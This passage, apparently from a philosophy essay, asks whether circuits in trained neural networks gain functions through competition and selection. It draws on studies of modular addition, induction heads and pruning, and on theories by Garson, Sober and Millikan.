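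Their network first looks up a list of 128 adjustable numbers for each hour. Training tends to arrange these lists in circles, which turn addition into rotation. There are 29 possible circles, one for each frequency. At frequency 1 the hours go round in their usual order, at frequency 2 each hour is two fifty-ninths of a turn from the last, and so on. Random numbers contain a little of every frequency, so all 29 are present at initialization, at roughly similar strengths. By the end of training, usually only three to five had much strength and formed clear circles.

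For each of ten sets of initial lists, Ding and colleagues trained the network 50 times from the same lists, varying the random weights in its other layers and the training examples. Frequencies that were stronger at the start survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. A frequency survived almost every time when they boosted it far above the others, and rarely when they weakened it far below the average. Frequencies that shrank least in the first four updates also survived more often. How circular a frequency's initial arrangement was made no clear difference.

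A simple classifier could predict with 83.8% accuracy whether a frequency would survive, based on its strength and rate of change at the fourth update. But if 24 to 26 of the 29 frequencies disappear, a rule that always predicts disappearance will be right 83% to 90% of the time. The classifier's accuracy therefore means little unless its data contained equal numbers of frequencies that survived and disappeared.

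The survival rates also don't establish that the frequencies affect one another, because we would see the same pattern if each frequency had to be strong enough to withstand weight decay, regardless of the others. Ding and colleagues got more informative results by deleting frequencies before training. When they kept only the frequency that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, others returned from zero, and the network finished with four circles. When they kept the two strongest, the network learned the task with those two alone. When they kept two frequencies picked at random, at least three circles survived. Whether a deleted frequency came back therefore depended on which others were present. The laser experiment showed something similar for axons, although Turney and Lichtman could remove a particular winning axon and watch what happened to a particular losing one.

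Weight decay mattered, as it does in the model. Without it, all 29 frequencies survived, and the network failed on new examples. With more weight decay, fewer frequencies survived. The error's slopes for the lists peaked after about 100 updates and were negligible after 1,000, and from then on weight decay caused most of the change. So the losing frequencies faded after the error had gone, like the smaller of the three-weight pathways.

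Waves of different frequencies are unrelated features in the sense of the model, but here they share an error because Ding and colleagues used cross-entropy. This loss approaches zero as the network gives the right answer a probability close to one, whichever frequencies contribute to that probability. Three circles were enough to bring the loss close to zero, which left almost no error to sustain the other 26. If the network had to reproduce every wave exactly, each frequency would have its own error and they would not compete. Whether two circuits compete can therefore depend on the choice of loss as well as on what the circuits do.

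The surviving circles also depend on each other. The network could not do the task with only one circle left, and its loss was still high with two. So a few other frequencies can help a given frequency, even though having many others can hinder it.

To measure these effects, Ding and colleagues fitted equations to the frequencies' strengths over the first 1,000 updates. They began with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey, but these had so many adjustable terms that small errors built up and the predictions broke down. A simpler equation worked well:

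rate of change of xᵢ = Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + … + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the strength of frequency i, bᵢ is a constant, and each A is the effect of one frequency on another. In the fit, some pairs were competitive and others cooperative. The fit remained good with most of the effects set to zero, which suggests that each frequency responds to only a few others.

But that conclusion depends on the fitting method. Ding and colleagues used Lasso regression, which sets an effect to zero unless it improves the fit enough. If all 29 frequencies were responding to one shared error, Lasso could attribute most of that response to the one or two frequencies that tracked the error best, so the sparse result is compatible with either few interactions or many.

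### A race that ends in competition

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the same task using a network with one middle layer of 512 neurons and a 23-hour clock, which has 11 frequencies. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11 and ends up with only one. He, Wang and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism and describe the frequencies as competing within each neuron.

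Their equations for early training give a different impression. Let α be the strength of a frequency in the weights leading into a neuron, β its strength in the weights leading out, and D the mismatch between the positions of the two waves. He and colleagues analyse a network whose activation function squares its input, and for a clock with p hours they derive

growth rate of α = 2p × α × β × cos D

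growth rate of β = p × α² × cos D

Neither equation contains a term for any other frequency or neuron, so each frequency grows independently. It grows faster if it starts out strong and well aligned, and growth also improves its alignment. He and colleagues prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same strength, the one with the smallest mismatch will very probably dominate.

The fastest frequency gets ahead without slowing the others down, so at this stage the frequencies are no more a population than Lewontin's two strains of bacteria with unlimited food. The two-pathway model explains why. When α and β are about equal, both grow at a rate proportional to the square of their size, as the weights in a three-weight pathway do. At the start of training, two such pathways together contribute only 0.009 of the output, so the error is still 0.991 and neither has noticeably reduced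 the error that drives the other's growth. If the error stayed at 1, the smaller pathway would also grow rapidly, only later. It loses because the larger one has eliminated the error by then.

Whether the early leader starts to hold the others back depends on what happens later in training. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the network trained on three-quarters of the possible sums, with weight decay. It first memorized these sums while every frequency in each neuron grew. Then the leading frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay removed the rest, and the network began to get new sums right. By then, the network as a whole had removed most of the error that might have sustained the losing frequencies. A losing frequency therefore competes with the same frequency in other neurons, where it may have won, as well as with the other ten in its own neuron.

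### Competing induction heads

The problem takes a more familiar form in language models, where two circuits can each predict the next word. Suppose a text has mentioned Alan Baker and the model must predict the word after a later "Alan". One kind of circuit uses memorized associations and predicts "Turing". Another, called an induction head, finds the earlier "Alan" and copies the word that followed it, "Baker". This takes two attention heads, which are the units in a Transformer that retrieve information from elsewhere in the text. One head labels each word with the word before it, and a head in a later layer uses those labels to find the word that came after "Alan".

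Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analysed simplified Transformers, made only of attention layers, as they learned such predictions from artificial sequences. The memorizing circuit formed first because it involves only one simple change to the network. They proved that once it is strong, it reduces the slopes for the induction head to a fraction

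f + (1 − f)v

of what they would otherwise be. Here f is the share of words too rare to memorize, and v is the share of common words that are followed by something other than their usual partner. If both are 10%, the induction head gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the slope it would have had alone.

The missing 81% comes from the cases that both circuits can handle, where the memorizing circuit has already removed the error. In the remaining cases the memorizing circuit makes no prediction or a wrong one, so the induction head's slopes are unaffected. Partial overlap has the same effect in this more realistic network as in the two-pathway model. The induction head still forms, but later, and the delay grows as rare words and unusual pairings become scarcer.

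Musat and colleagues found stronger competition among induction heads. In a Transformer with three layers and one attention head in each, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Any of these three circuits would solve the task, so only one has to form. The researchers varied the initial strength of two of the circuits' parts and recorded which circuit the network learned.

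Starting points that led to the 2–3 circuit were sharply separated from those that led to the 1–2 or 1–3 circuit, while the boundary between the latter two was blurred. Musat and colleagues suggest that the 1–2 and 1–3 circuits cooperate because both use the head in layer 1 to label each word with the one before it, so strengthening that step for one circuit strengthens it for the other. The 2–3 circuit uses layers 2 and 3 in ways that conflict with what the other two need from them. Circuits then compete for attention heads as well as for the error.

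A circuit's own initial strength did not always predict whether it would form. The 1–2 circuit seemed to need a strong start both in one of its own parts and in a part that belongs only to the 2–3 circuit. Musat and colleagues suggest that a stronger 2–3 circuit suppresses the 1–3 circuit, which allows the 1–2 circuit to form. If the circuits developed independently, a stronger 2–3 circuit would not help the 1–2 circuit. If the explanation is right, this is the best evidence so far that circuits in a network affect whether others form, though it comes from small networks on an artificial task.

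### Replicator dynamics

One proposal applies the replicator equation, a mathematical model of natural selection, to pruning. In this equation, each type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average fitness, so types with below-average fitness become less common.

Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, gave each of the 768 middle neurons in a digit-reading network an extra number, its "mass", which multiplies the neuron's weights. All the masses start at 1. Training alternates between gradient descent on the weights and an update of the masses:

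new mass = old mass + rate × old mass × (fitness − average fitness)

Shah and Khan define a neuron's fitness as how steeply the loss changes with the neuron's mass, minus a small penalty on large mass. They expect the masses of less fit neurons to shrink almost to zero, so that training prunes the network without a pruning schedule.

This method assumes competition. Every neuron's update includes the average fitness, so each neuron affects all 767 others by design. Gradient descent on the weights does not produce this rule, and ordinary networks have no masses. The definition of fitness is also questionable because it uses the size of the slope but ignores its sign. A neuron that would increase the loss if its mass grew counts as just as fit as one that would reduce the loss by the same amount.

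The experiment did not produce extinction either. In a single run on MNIST, the network reached 98.1% accuracy, and no neuron's mass fell below 0.6. Shah and Khan then removed the lowest-mass neurons themselves, setting the threshold to get the amount of pruning they wanted. Accuracy fell to 95.5% with 35% of the neurons removed and to about 88% with half removed. The masses therefore contain some information about which neurons matter, but the researchers did the selecting, as in Frankle and Carbin's experiments.

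We can derive a replicator equation from ordinary gradient flow in the two-pathway model, but it proves less than it seems to. Let s be the first pathway's share of the total contribution, and let g₁ and g₂ be the pathways' growth rates in proportion to their size. Then

rate of change of s = s × (g₁ − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average of the two rates, weighted by the pathways' shares. This is exactly the replicator equation, with growth rate in the role of fitness. But it is true of any two positive quantities that change smoothly, including the balances of two bank accounts that pay different rates of interest. One balance can come to dwarf the other without taking a penny from it. Like Price's equation, the replicator equation describes a change in shares whether or not the members affect each other. In the two-pathway model, the evidence of competition is that g₁ and g₂ both contain the shared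 error.

### What counts as one competitor

The examples so far involve pathways, frequencies and induction heads, but the argument about functions concerned subnetworks. Subnetworks are poorly suited to competing with one another because their masks overlap.

In the ten-weight network, any two subnetworks with seven weights share at least four. Heavier pruning still leaves many subnetworks that overlap almost entirely. A subnetwork with 3.6% of Lenet's weights has about 9,600 of them, and we could make about 2.5 billion other subnetworks of the same size by swapping one of these for one of the 256,000 missing weights. Each would share all but one of its weights with the original, so training could hardly preserve the original and eliminate the others.

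A subnetwork can lose a competition only if it can disappear while its rivals stay intact, as when one axon withdraws from a muscle fibre and leaves the other whole. Subnetworks overlap, so removing a single weight breaks every subnetwork that contains it. That is half of all possible subnetworks, and it would be odd to say that they had lost a struggle with the other half.

Linkage, the proportion of possible pairs whose members affect each other, is informative only once we have chosen the right units. If we count two subnetworks as linked whenever they share a weight, 94% of the pairs in the ten-weight network are linked. That is far above the 0.5 threshold Garson once suggested, but it measures only how many pairs overlap.

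Single weights do not overlap, and any one of them can shrink to zero while the rest remain. They are also the part of a network that most closely resembles synapses. But a weight has no effect on the network's output without the rest of its pathway. In the two-pathway model, weights in the same pathway help each other grow, and only pathways compete. If a weight belongs to several pathways, its neighbours will include both weights that help it grow and weights that compete with it.

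Neurons don't overlap either, but a neuron often has several functions or shares one with other neurons. In the toy networks of Bebchuk and Shavit, one neuron could contain codes for several clauses. In the network that He and colleagues studied, 512 neurons were split among 11 frequencies, or about 47 per frequency, so losing one neuron would hardly affect the network's use of that neuron's frequency.

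Frequencies are the clearest example of components that can survive or disappear separately, because we can always remove one from a set of numbers without changing the others. But whether training eliminates any depends on whether we count them across the whole network or within each neuron. In a single training run of He and colleagues' network, all 11 frequencies survive somewhere in the network, but each neuron keeps one and loses ten, so 5,120 of the 5,632 neuron-frequency pairs are lost.

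A frequency is also not a subnetwork in the sense of the lottery ticket hypothesis. Ding and colleagues suggest treating circles as subnetworks, but each circle, like the 28 it competes with, is a pattern spread over all 7,552 numbers in the lists. No mask can keep one circle and remove the others, because cutting any connection disturbs them all. The same is true of the induction heads, whose parts Musat and colleagues identify as patterns across whole grids of weights. They call the induction head a winning ticket because a two-layer network learned in much the same way when they confined its training to four such patterns. But they did this by projecting the weights back onto those patterns after every step, not by removing connections.

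The competing units are therefore circuits in the looser sense, meaning patterns of weights that do a job, and the third condition is plausible only if "subnetwork" means the same thing. The table gives linkage for several groups. The second and third rows use the two ends of the uncertainty range for Ding and colleagues' frequencies, and the last row describes an imaginary network with 100 unrelated jobs and three candidate circuits for each.

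| Group | Linked pairs | Possible pairs | Linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subnetworks of the ten-weight network, counting overlap | 494,252 | 523,776 | 0.94 |
| 29 frequencies, if all draw on one error | 406 | 406 | 1.00 |
| 29 frequencies, if each responds to two others | At most 58 | 406 | At most 0.14 |
| Three possible induction heads | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 300 circuits, three for each of 100 jobs | 300 | 44,850 | 0.007 |

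The three circuits behind induction heads are the best example of subnetworks that form a population, because each seems to affect the other two by competing or cooperating with them. That would give them a linkage of 1, meaning that every member affects every other. Three rocks in a pile also have a linkage of 1, however, so this value alone is weak evidence of a population. A better reason to call the circuits a population is that they draw on the same error and need the same attention heads.

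Garson's reply about large brain regions works for the last row too, so we should count only the three circuits that could do a particular job and leave out the other 297. A trained network would then contain many small populations of competing circuits, along with circuits that never had a rival. If Garson is right that growth without rivals creates no new functions, the circuits without rivals would gain none from this process, however useful they were. Nobody has worked out how many circuits in a large language model had rivals and how many did not.

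The fact that circuits share an error also doesn't distinguish them from crystals in a saturated solution. With weight decay, a large three-weight pathway outlasts a small one, just as a large crystal outlasts a smaller crystal. If circuits have functions and crystals do not, the difference must lie in the reasons that some circuits and crystals outlast others.

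## Are subnetworks kept because of what they do?

The last of the four conditions is that training keeps circuits because of what they do. Circuits fail this condition if they survive only because of their size, as large crystals outlast small ones. The two-pathway model gives some reason to worry about this, since both pathways did the same job and the one with larger starting weights prevailed.

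### Selection of and selection for

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, uses a child's toy to separate what selection favours from what merely comes along with it. The toy contains balls and a stack of disks, each with smaller holes than the disk above. The largest balls are all red, the middle-sized ones all yellow and the smallest all green. After a good shake, the red balls are at the top, the yellow ones in the middle and the green ones at the bottom. There was selection of green balls, since they got through to the bottom, but the selection was for being small rather than for being green, because a ball's size determines whether it fits through the holes.

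Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than they would with the alternatives present in the population. There is selection of a trait if organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason. A trait's function depends on selection for. Natural selection favoured animals with thumping hearts because those hearts pumped blood, so the heart's function is to pump blood, not to thump.

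Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that this distinction applies in nature. If two traits always occur together, they argued, there cannot be selection for one and not the other, because natural selection has no mind to tell them apart. Sober replies that selection for a trait is a matter of cause and effect, which experiments can reveal. A drinker can find out whether whisky or ice causes tipsiness by having each without the other. An experimenter could muffle the sound of a heart while it keeps pumping, or knock out one of two genes that always occur together. Such experiments are easy in a network, because researchers can set the starting weights to any values.

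Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, objects that the toy makes selection look like a filter, although selection can happen when nothing is filtered out. In Luque's example, every bird on an island with plenty of food breeds, but the genes of a pair that digests food twice as fast spread fastest, much like Lewontin's faster-dividing bacteria. The toy's balls also stay the same, whereas circuits change as training sorts them. Even so, changing one property at a time works as a test for circuits as well as for balls.

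### Usefulness and a head start

Suppose two pathways have three weights each, and weight decay of 0.01 removes a pathway when too little error is left to sustain it. The right answer depends on a single feature. A useful pathway carries that feature, a half-useful one carries a feature that has a correlation of 0.5 with it, and a useless one carries an unrelated feature. The table shows which pathway lasts when we vary usefulness and starting weights separately.

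| First pathway | Second pathway | Pathway that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Useful, weights of 0.2 | Useful, weights of 0.1 | First |
| Useful, weights of 0.1 | Useful, weights of 0.2 | Second |
| Useless, weights of 0.2 | Useful, weights of 0.1 | Second |
| Half-useful, weights of 0.4 | Useful, weights of 0.1 | Second |

A pathway's size and usefulness both matter. When two pathways are equally useful, the larger one wins, and swapping their sizes reverses the result. But if the larger pathway is useless and the smaller one is useful, the smaller one grows as the larger one shrinks.

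Whether training kept a pathway because of what it does therefore depends on which alternative we compare it with. Training keeps a useful pathway over a useless one because the useful one lowers the loss, but it keeps that pathway over an equally useful one because its weights happened to start larger. Sober's definition compares a trait with the alternatives present in the population, so if every pathway in the population does the job equally well, there can be no selection for doing it.

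The useless pathway is not a good rival, however, because it carries an unrelated feature, so the two pathways do not compete for error or belong to one population. Only the comparison with the half-useful pathway, which draws on the same error as the useful one, satisfies both the third and fourth conditions. The half-useful pathway starts with a contribution 64 times as large as its rival's and grows until it supplies about half of the output, but it leaves most of the error in place. The remaining error drives the useful pathway's growth, and as that pathway takes over, the error gradient starts to shrink the half-useful one. Here training keeps the useful pathway over its competitor because it does the job better. This outcome isn't guaranteed, because if the useful pathway's weights had started at 0.01, weight decay would have removed it before it could grow.

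The main example in Garson and Papineau's *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* also involves rivals that do different things. A rat encounters edible red things and inedible blue things. One synapse makes the rat try to eat red things and another makes it try to eat blue ones. The first brings food and survives, while the second does neither, so the first gains the function of causing feeding. If both synapses had brought the same food and only one had survived, its success in feeding the rat would not explain why it outlasted the other.

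A win by the larger of two equally useful pathways resembles drift, in which one of two equally fit variants takes over by chance, but the chance comes at a different time. In the simplified model of a muscle fibre, chance acts during the competition, so an axon with seven of the ten sites still loses three times in ten. In the pathway model, chance acts only when the program draws the starting weights, and the larger pathway always wins after that. By Sober's definition, this is selection for starting size. But starting size is not an activity, and the random draw had nothing to do with the job, so this kind of win no more gives the winner a function than drift does.

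As a defender could answer, the larger pathway does more of the job from the beginning, and it wins by removing error that would otherwise train its rival. So we cannot say training kept the pathway for its size instead of its job. Artiga (2011) points out in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* that Sober's test distinguishes causes from non-causes and cannot choose between two properties that were both causes. But Garson's theory is about why some things last and others don't. A runner with a head start wins by running, yet running does not explain why an equally fast rival lost. Likewise, doing the job does not explain why the larger pathway lasted and its rival didn't.

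Experiments on modular addition show the difference between being selected and being selected for a particular property. Ding and colleagues picked two frequencies at random, set the strength of one to a fraction of the other's, and reduced the rest almost to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker survived more often when they made it stronger. Since they chose the frequencies at random, a frequency's number seems to have little effect on whether it survives. If frequency 7 survives, training has selected it, but not because it is frequency 7.

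A wave's phase (its position) matters as well as its strength. In the network that He and colleagues analysed, a neuron adds two waves, one for each number, and squares the result, which doubles their phase. The neuron favours the right sum only if the wave in its outgoing weights has that doubled phase. A frequency that starts close to this match grows faster, so it can overtake a stronger frequency that is badly matched. The match affects how well the neuron works, so in this respect training favours frequencies for what they do.

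### What a slope measures

A more general objection to the idea that gradient descent keeps circuits because of what they do is that it changes weights based on predicted effects, without testing whether the changes helped. Stripes spread among zebras because they actually deterred flies. Gradient descent instead changes each weight using its slope, which is the rate at which the loss would change if the weight were slightly different. In the ten-weight network, a learning rate of 0.2 more than doubled the loss, but plain gradient descent would have kept the new weights anyway. By contrast, the program that bred masks tested every mask and discarded the poor ones.

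A circuit with two weights, p and q, shows how much difference this can make. If the input is 1, the circuit contributes p × q to the output. If the remaining error is e and training takes the same very small steps as in the pathway model, p grows at the rate e × q and q grows at the rate e × p. Suppose two such circuits share one error, and the correct output is 1.

| Circuit | Starting weights | Contribution at the start | Contribution at the end |
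|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Uneven | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.72 |

The two circuits contribute equally to the output at first, but one ends up contributing more than twice as much as the other. The circuit with uneven weights pulls ahead because a small increase in its weaker weight, multiplied by 0.9, would have a large effect on the output. It gains its early lead because of what it would do after a change, rather than what it has already done. A circuit with weights of 0.9 and 0 would also grow, even though it contributes nothing at the start.

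The best reply is that the slopes also depend on what a circuit is doing now. We can measure a circuit's total size by p² + q². Since p grows at the rate e × q, p² grows at the rate 2 × e × p × q, and so does q². Therefore

rate of change of (p² + q²) = 4 × e × (p × q)

The last factor is the circuit's actual contribution to the output. When the output is too low, a circuit that raises it gains size in proportion to its contribution, and one that lowers it loses size. The even and uneven circuits gain size at the same rate at first because they contribute the same amount. The circuit with weights of 0.9 and 0 initially contributes nothing, so it gains no size at the first instant. Its second weight starts to grow, and once that weight is above zero, the circuit contributes to the output and its total size increases.

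The reply is stronger when training uses weight decay. Decay removes a fixed share of a circuit's size at every update, and only the circuit's contribution can offset this shrinkage. A circuit that remains after thousands of updates has usually contributed throughout and would have faded if it had stopped, so it was kept because of what it did. Without weight decay, the slopes vanish once the error is gone, and every circuit stays as it is, whether useful or not. Its survival from then on is no evidence that it was useful.

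So the reply works for how circuits are kept, but not for how they are built. A circuit lasts under weight decay because of what it does. The effect that changing its weights would have helps to explain how quickly it grows, and so which of two similar circuits takes over. The formula also assumes separate pathways, but circuits in a real network share weights, so a weight may last because of what it contributes to one circuit and keep another going as a side effect.

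Even with these limits, the fourth condition seems to hold for circuits that outlasted a less useful competitor in training with weight decay, but it fails for those that outlasted only equally useful ones. Nobody has counted how many circuits in a large network belong to each group.

### Pruning by size

The pruning that produces winning tickets is a different process, in which the experimenter removes the smallest weights after training. This rule selects for magnitude. Useful weights also tend to survive, because training tends to enlarge the weights in circuits that contribute to performance. But usefulness is like the green colour in Sober's toy, which sorts balls by size and lets the green ones through only because they are small.

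We can separate the two in the ten-weight network. After its one update, its three smallest weights were those from input 2 to A, from B to the output and from input 3 to B. If we divide all four weights into B by 4 and multiply B's outgoing weight by 4, B's value falls to a quarter of what it was, but the larger outgoing weight compensates, so the network gives the same output for every input. The three smallest weights are now all on connections into B, at 0.050, 0.051 and 0.076. The connection from input 2 to A, which was pruned first before, is now kept, so the mask has changed even though the weights together do the same thing.

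A weight's presence in a winning ticket is therefore weak evidence that it has a function by selection. To show that it does, we need to know why it lasted during training, before pruning.

### Which effect is the function?

Suppose training keeps an edge-detecting circuit over a poorer rival because of what it does. We could describe what it does as detecting edges or as lowering the training loss, and it is hard to say which is its function. Philosophers have the same difficulty with frogs, which snap at any small, dark, moving thing. In the frogs' usual surroundings, such things are mostly flies, which are food and so help frogs survive and reproduce. It is unclear whether the frog's visual system is for detecting flies, food, or anything small, dark and moving.

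Artiga reports one attempt to settle the matter by asking what frogs would have evolved to catch if these properties had not occurred together. If flies had not been food, frogs would presumably have evolved to catch something else that was. But Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths pointed out that, by the same reasoning, if food had not improved fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did. The frog's visual system would then be for detecting fitness-enhancing things, and Artiga adds that the same would be true of every animal's senses. Goode and Griffiths concluded that several descriptions can be right at once, each suited to a different branch of biology. Artiga objects that this makes the answer depend on the interests of the person asking.

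Training keeps a circuit because it lowers the loss, but the circuit's function is better described as what it does to lower the loss, such as detecting edges. If lowering the loss were itself the function, every circuit that training keeps for its usefulness would have the same function, and none could perform it after training, when a circuit can no longer lower the training loss. Similarly, hearts improve fitness by pumping blood, and we say that they are for pumping.

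This leaves open which feature a circuit is for detecting when two features went together in the training data. Suppose every training photograph of a boat also shows water, no other training photograph does, and a circuit that responds to water makes the classifier output "boat". Garson and Papineau describe two ways to settle the equivalent question about the rat. On the more usual view, the synapse's activity stands for what the resulting behaviour needs in order to succeed, something edible. On Karen Neander's view, it stands for what the synapse responds to, something red. The circuit would be for detecting boats on the first view and water on the second. Garson and Papineau don't choose between these views, since the synapse gains a new function either way.

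The circuit might also fit a quirk of the data. Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, imagines two mice that fall ill after a meal. One has eaten poisonous aconite and learns to avoid it. The other has eaten blackberries that acid rain fell on that morning, and learns to avoid blackberries, the most nutritious fruit in its diet. The second mouse seems to have made a mistake, but both learned in the same way. Carolyn Price, whose argument Artiga discusses, concludes that learning alone cannot supply the standard by which the second mouse went wrong. In Price's view, that standard comes from the function evolution gave the mouse's ability to learn.

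The same problem can arise in a network if somebody has labelled one photograph of a dog as a cat. A circuit that recognizes this photograph and makes the network answer "cat" lowers the training loss. If training keeps the circuit over a less effective rival for that reason, its function is to produce the wrong answer, and it works properly when it does so. Any standard by which the circuit is a mistake must come from something other than its own selection.

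### When a circuit misfires

A circuit that has a function could fail to perform it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a possible example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information to answer. When a question is about somebody well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, another group of features becomes active and suppresses that default, so the model answers. When the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, these features may still suppress the default, and the model makes something up.

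Here the features have failed at their function if they are for responding to people the model has information about, but not if they are for responding to familiar names. The first function fits the fourth condition better, because letting the model answer would generally have lowered the loss only when it had an answer to give. This assumes that training kept the features for that reason and that they had a less useful rival. Anthropic traced how the circuit works but not how training produced it.

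Even on the second description, the circuit need not be broken. *Learning and Selection* points out that most sperm never fertilize an egg, although that is what they are for, while a badly deformed heart cannot pump at all. The misfiring features are more like the sperm, because they work as they always have, but on a name that the model learned to recognize without learning much about the person. Setting enough of the circuit's weights to zero that it no longer responded even to Michael Jordan would make it more like the deformed heart. We could find that kind of damage by comparing the circuit with an intact copy, but to recognize a misfire as a failure, we would also have to know what training had kept the circuit for.

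## Functions that do not depend on selection among subnetworks

On Garson's theory, a circuit gains no function from training, however useful it is, if it never had rivals or outlasted only rivals that were equally useful. But it might get a function from another source, such as the training procedure that produced it, and it would not need rivals for that.

### A pattern no chameleon has worn before

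A chameleon on an unfamiliar branch may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. Natural selection cannot have favoured that particular pattern, yet it seems to be for hiding the chameleon. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, sets out how Ruth Millikan explains this:

1. The mechanism that rearranges pigment in the skin has a relational function, which is to produce a colour that matches whatever the chameleon is sitting on. Selection favoured earlier mechanisms because they did this.
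2. When the chameleon sits on a green and brown branch, the mechanism acquires an adapted function, which is to produce a green and brown pattern.
3. The pattern has a derived function, which it inherits from the mechanism. It is for whatever the mechanism achieves by producing it, in this case hiding the chameleon from predators.

Real chameleons may also change colour to signal to one another, but the example works if we assume that they do it to hide.

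Training could work in a similar way, with the data in the role of the branch. Gradient descent takes whatever data the engineers supply and produces weights that suit it. If the function of gradient descent is to produce such weights, they inherit the function of doing the task, even though no earlier network had those weights. The circuits would not need to compete or form a population.

However, the training procedure must have a function itself to pass one on. This condition seems easy to meet. Engineers copy training procedures from project to project and drop the ones that work badly, which is roughly the history the traditional theory requires. People also designed these procedures for a purpose. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that every real form of learning comes from either natural selection or design, and so has a function.

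It is harder to say what function a single circuit inherits. As Garson describes Millikan's view, the brain's capacity to select synapses has the function of adapting the animal to its surroundings, and each new arrangement of synapses inherits that general function. By this reasoning, an edge-detecting circuit would have the function of helping the network with its task, as would every other useful circuit. For its function to be detecting edges, training would need a more specific relational function, such as producing detectors for whichever features of the data are useful. Training plausibly has such a function, since one attraction of deep networks is that they find useful features nobody specified. But whether it does depends on why engineers kept using the procedure, and we could not find that out by examining the circuit.

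Derived functions also explain how a circuit can be a mistake even though training kept it for what it does. Artiga explains this way the case of a mouse that learned to avoid blackberries after acid rain had fallen on them. The mouse's learning mechanism follows a rule against eating anything that smells like food that made it sick, and it evolved because that rule usually protects mice from poison. The mouse followed the rule, but here the rule did not serve its purpose. Similarly, a circuit that memorizes a photograph of a dog with the label "cat" lowers the training loss, but it is a mistake relative to the engineers' purpose in lowering that loss, which is to get networks that do well on new photographs.

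### Is the detour necessary?

Garson accepts that derived functions exist but considers them a needlessly roundabout way to explain new functions in the brain. Under the traditional theory, only things that reproduce can have direct functions, so giving functions to anything else takes what Garson calls "cumbersome tactics". Garson would rather drop the requirement that things reproduce.

Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing to the traditional theory. If the pigment mechanism is supposed to match its background and the background is green, it is supposed to produce green. The adapted function is the relational function with the circumstances filled in, and the derived function follows from it. Garson's theory will also have derived functions, because a mechanism that gained a relational function through retention could pass functions on to its products.

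They also disagree about addictive drugs, which release dopamine without the usual reward and so strengthen the synapses that lead to drug-taking. Garson and Papineau argue that these synapses gain a function by selection but inherit none from the learning mechanism, because it is not working normally. Roloff answers that Millikan requires only that the process be approximately normal. A stricter rule would imply that false beliefs have no functions, since something has usually gone wrong in producing them. Roloff does not take this to refute Garson's theory, because a thing can have both selected and inherited functions.

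The detour is useful for neural networks because it can give functions to circuits that never had rivals. But gradient descent applies the same rule to every weight, so its normal operation also produces useless circuits. If coming from training were enough, as Millikan's leniency suggests, a circuit that did nothing would have a function that it was failing to perform. It seems better to say that a circuit inherits a function only if training built it in roughly the way it builds useful circuits, by strengthening it as it helps to reduce error.

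### What the designers meant

A can-opener is for opening cans because somebody designed it to do that. Its parts have functions too. The handle turns a cog, which turns the blade that cuts the can. In *Learning and Selection*, Kingsbury imagines parts from other devices coming together by accident to form something that opens cans. The whole would not be for anything, even though each part would still have its function. We therefore can't work out what a whole is for by adding up the functions of its parts.

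A trained network is the reverse case, because the whole network has a designed function but its edge-detecting circuit does not. We could say that the engineers meant training to build whatever circuits would be useful. That intention is about the training procedure, and only the data determine that an edge detector is one of them. The circuit would then have a derived function, much as the chameleon's pattern does.

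A circuit could later acquire an intended function if researchers found it and kept it in the next version of the network so that it would detect edges there. That function would not explain why training had produced the circuit.

### Trial and error

Selection can also happen among behaviours. An animal in a box might run, jump or pull a lever. If only pulling the lever brings food, the animal comes to do it more often than the alternatives. As with the infant's piercing cry, Millikan and Garson agree that this selection gives the behaviour a function but disagree about whether it involves copying.

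Kingsbury accepts that this kind of learning may be selection but argues that most human learning is not. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France forgets the typeface and the sentence's position on the page, but does not reject a rival hypothesis, such as that London is the capital. Infants also learn to tell colours apart long before anyone could reward them for getting colours right.

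Even a gardener who tests ways of growing tomatoes is a doubtful case for Kingsbury. Promising hypotheses lead to modified versions, but the successful one becomes a belief and has no descendants. It survives without reproducing, which is enough for Garson but not for Kingsbury.

Kingsbury adds that even if people acquired concepts by selection, this would not give their beliefs functions, because the functions of parts do not add up to a function for the whole. Anyone who wants to attribute functions to beliefs may therefore have to use Millikan's detour.

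Artiga grants that much learning is not selection, but argues that learning from rewards both fulfils an old function and creates new ones. A rat learns to press a lever when a light is on because doing so brings food. The rule it inherited is closer to "do whatever gets reinforced", since evolution cannot have given rats a rule about levers and lights. In Artiga's view, following the inherited rule is the same thing as acquiring a new function, so the rat's new behaviour has a function both by inheritance and by selection. A circuit could also have a function in both ways, if a training procedure whose function is to build useful circuits also kept that circuit over a less useful rival.

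### Rewards and right answers

Reinforcement learning is the form of machine learning closest to trial and error. The system acts, then receives a numerical reward and information about the resulting situation. In supervised learning, the system gets the right answer for each input, and its outputs do not affect which inputs come next. Butlin argues that both kinds of training create functions but only reinforcement learning creates goals.

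Butlin's example of supervised learning is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects, such as answering "panda" when the picture shows a panda. The example of reinforcement learning is a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games, with the score as its reward. It used a method called Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each move and corrects the estimate by a fraction of this error:

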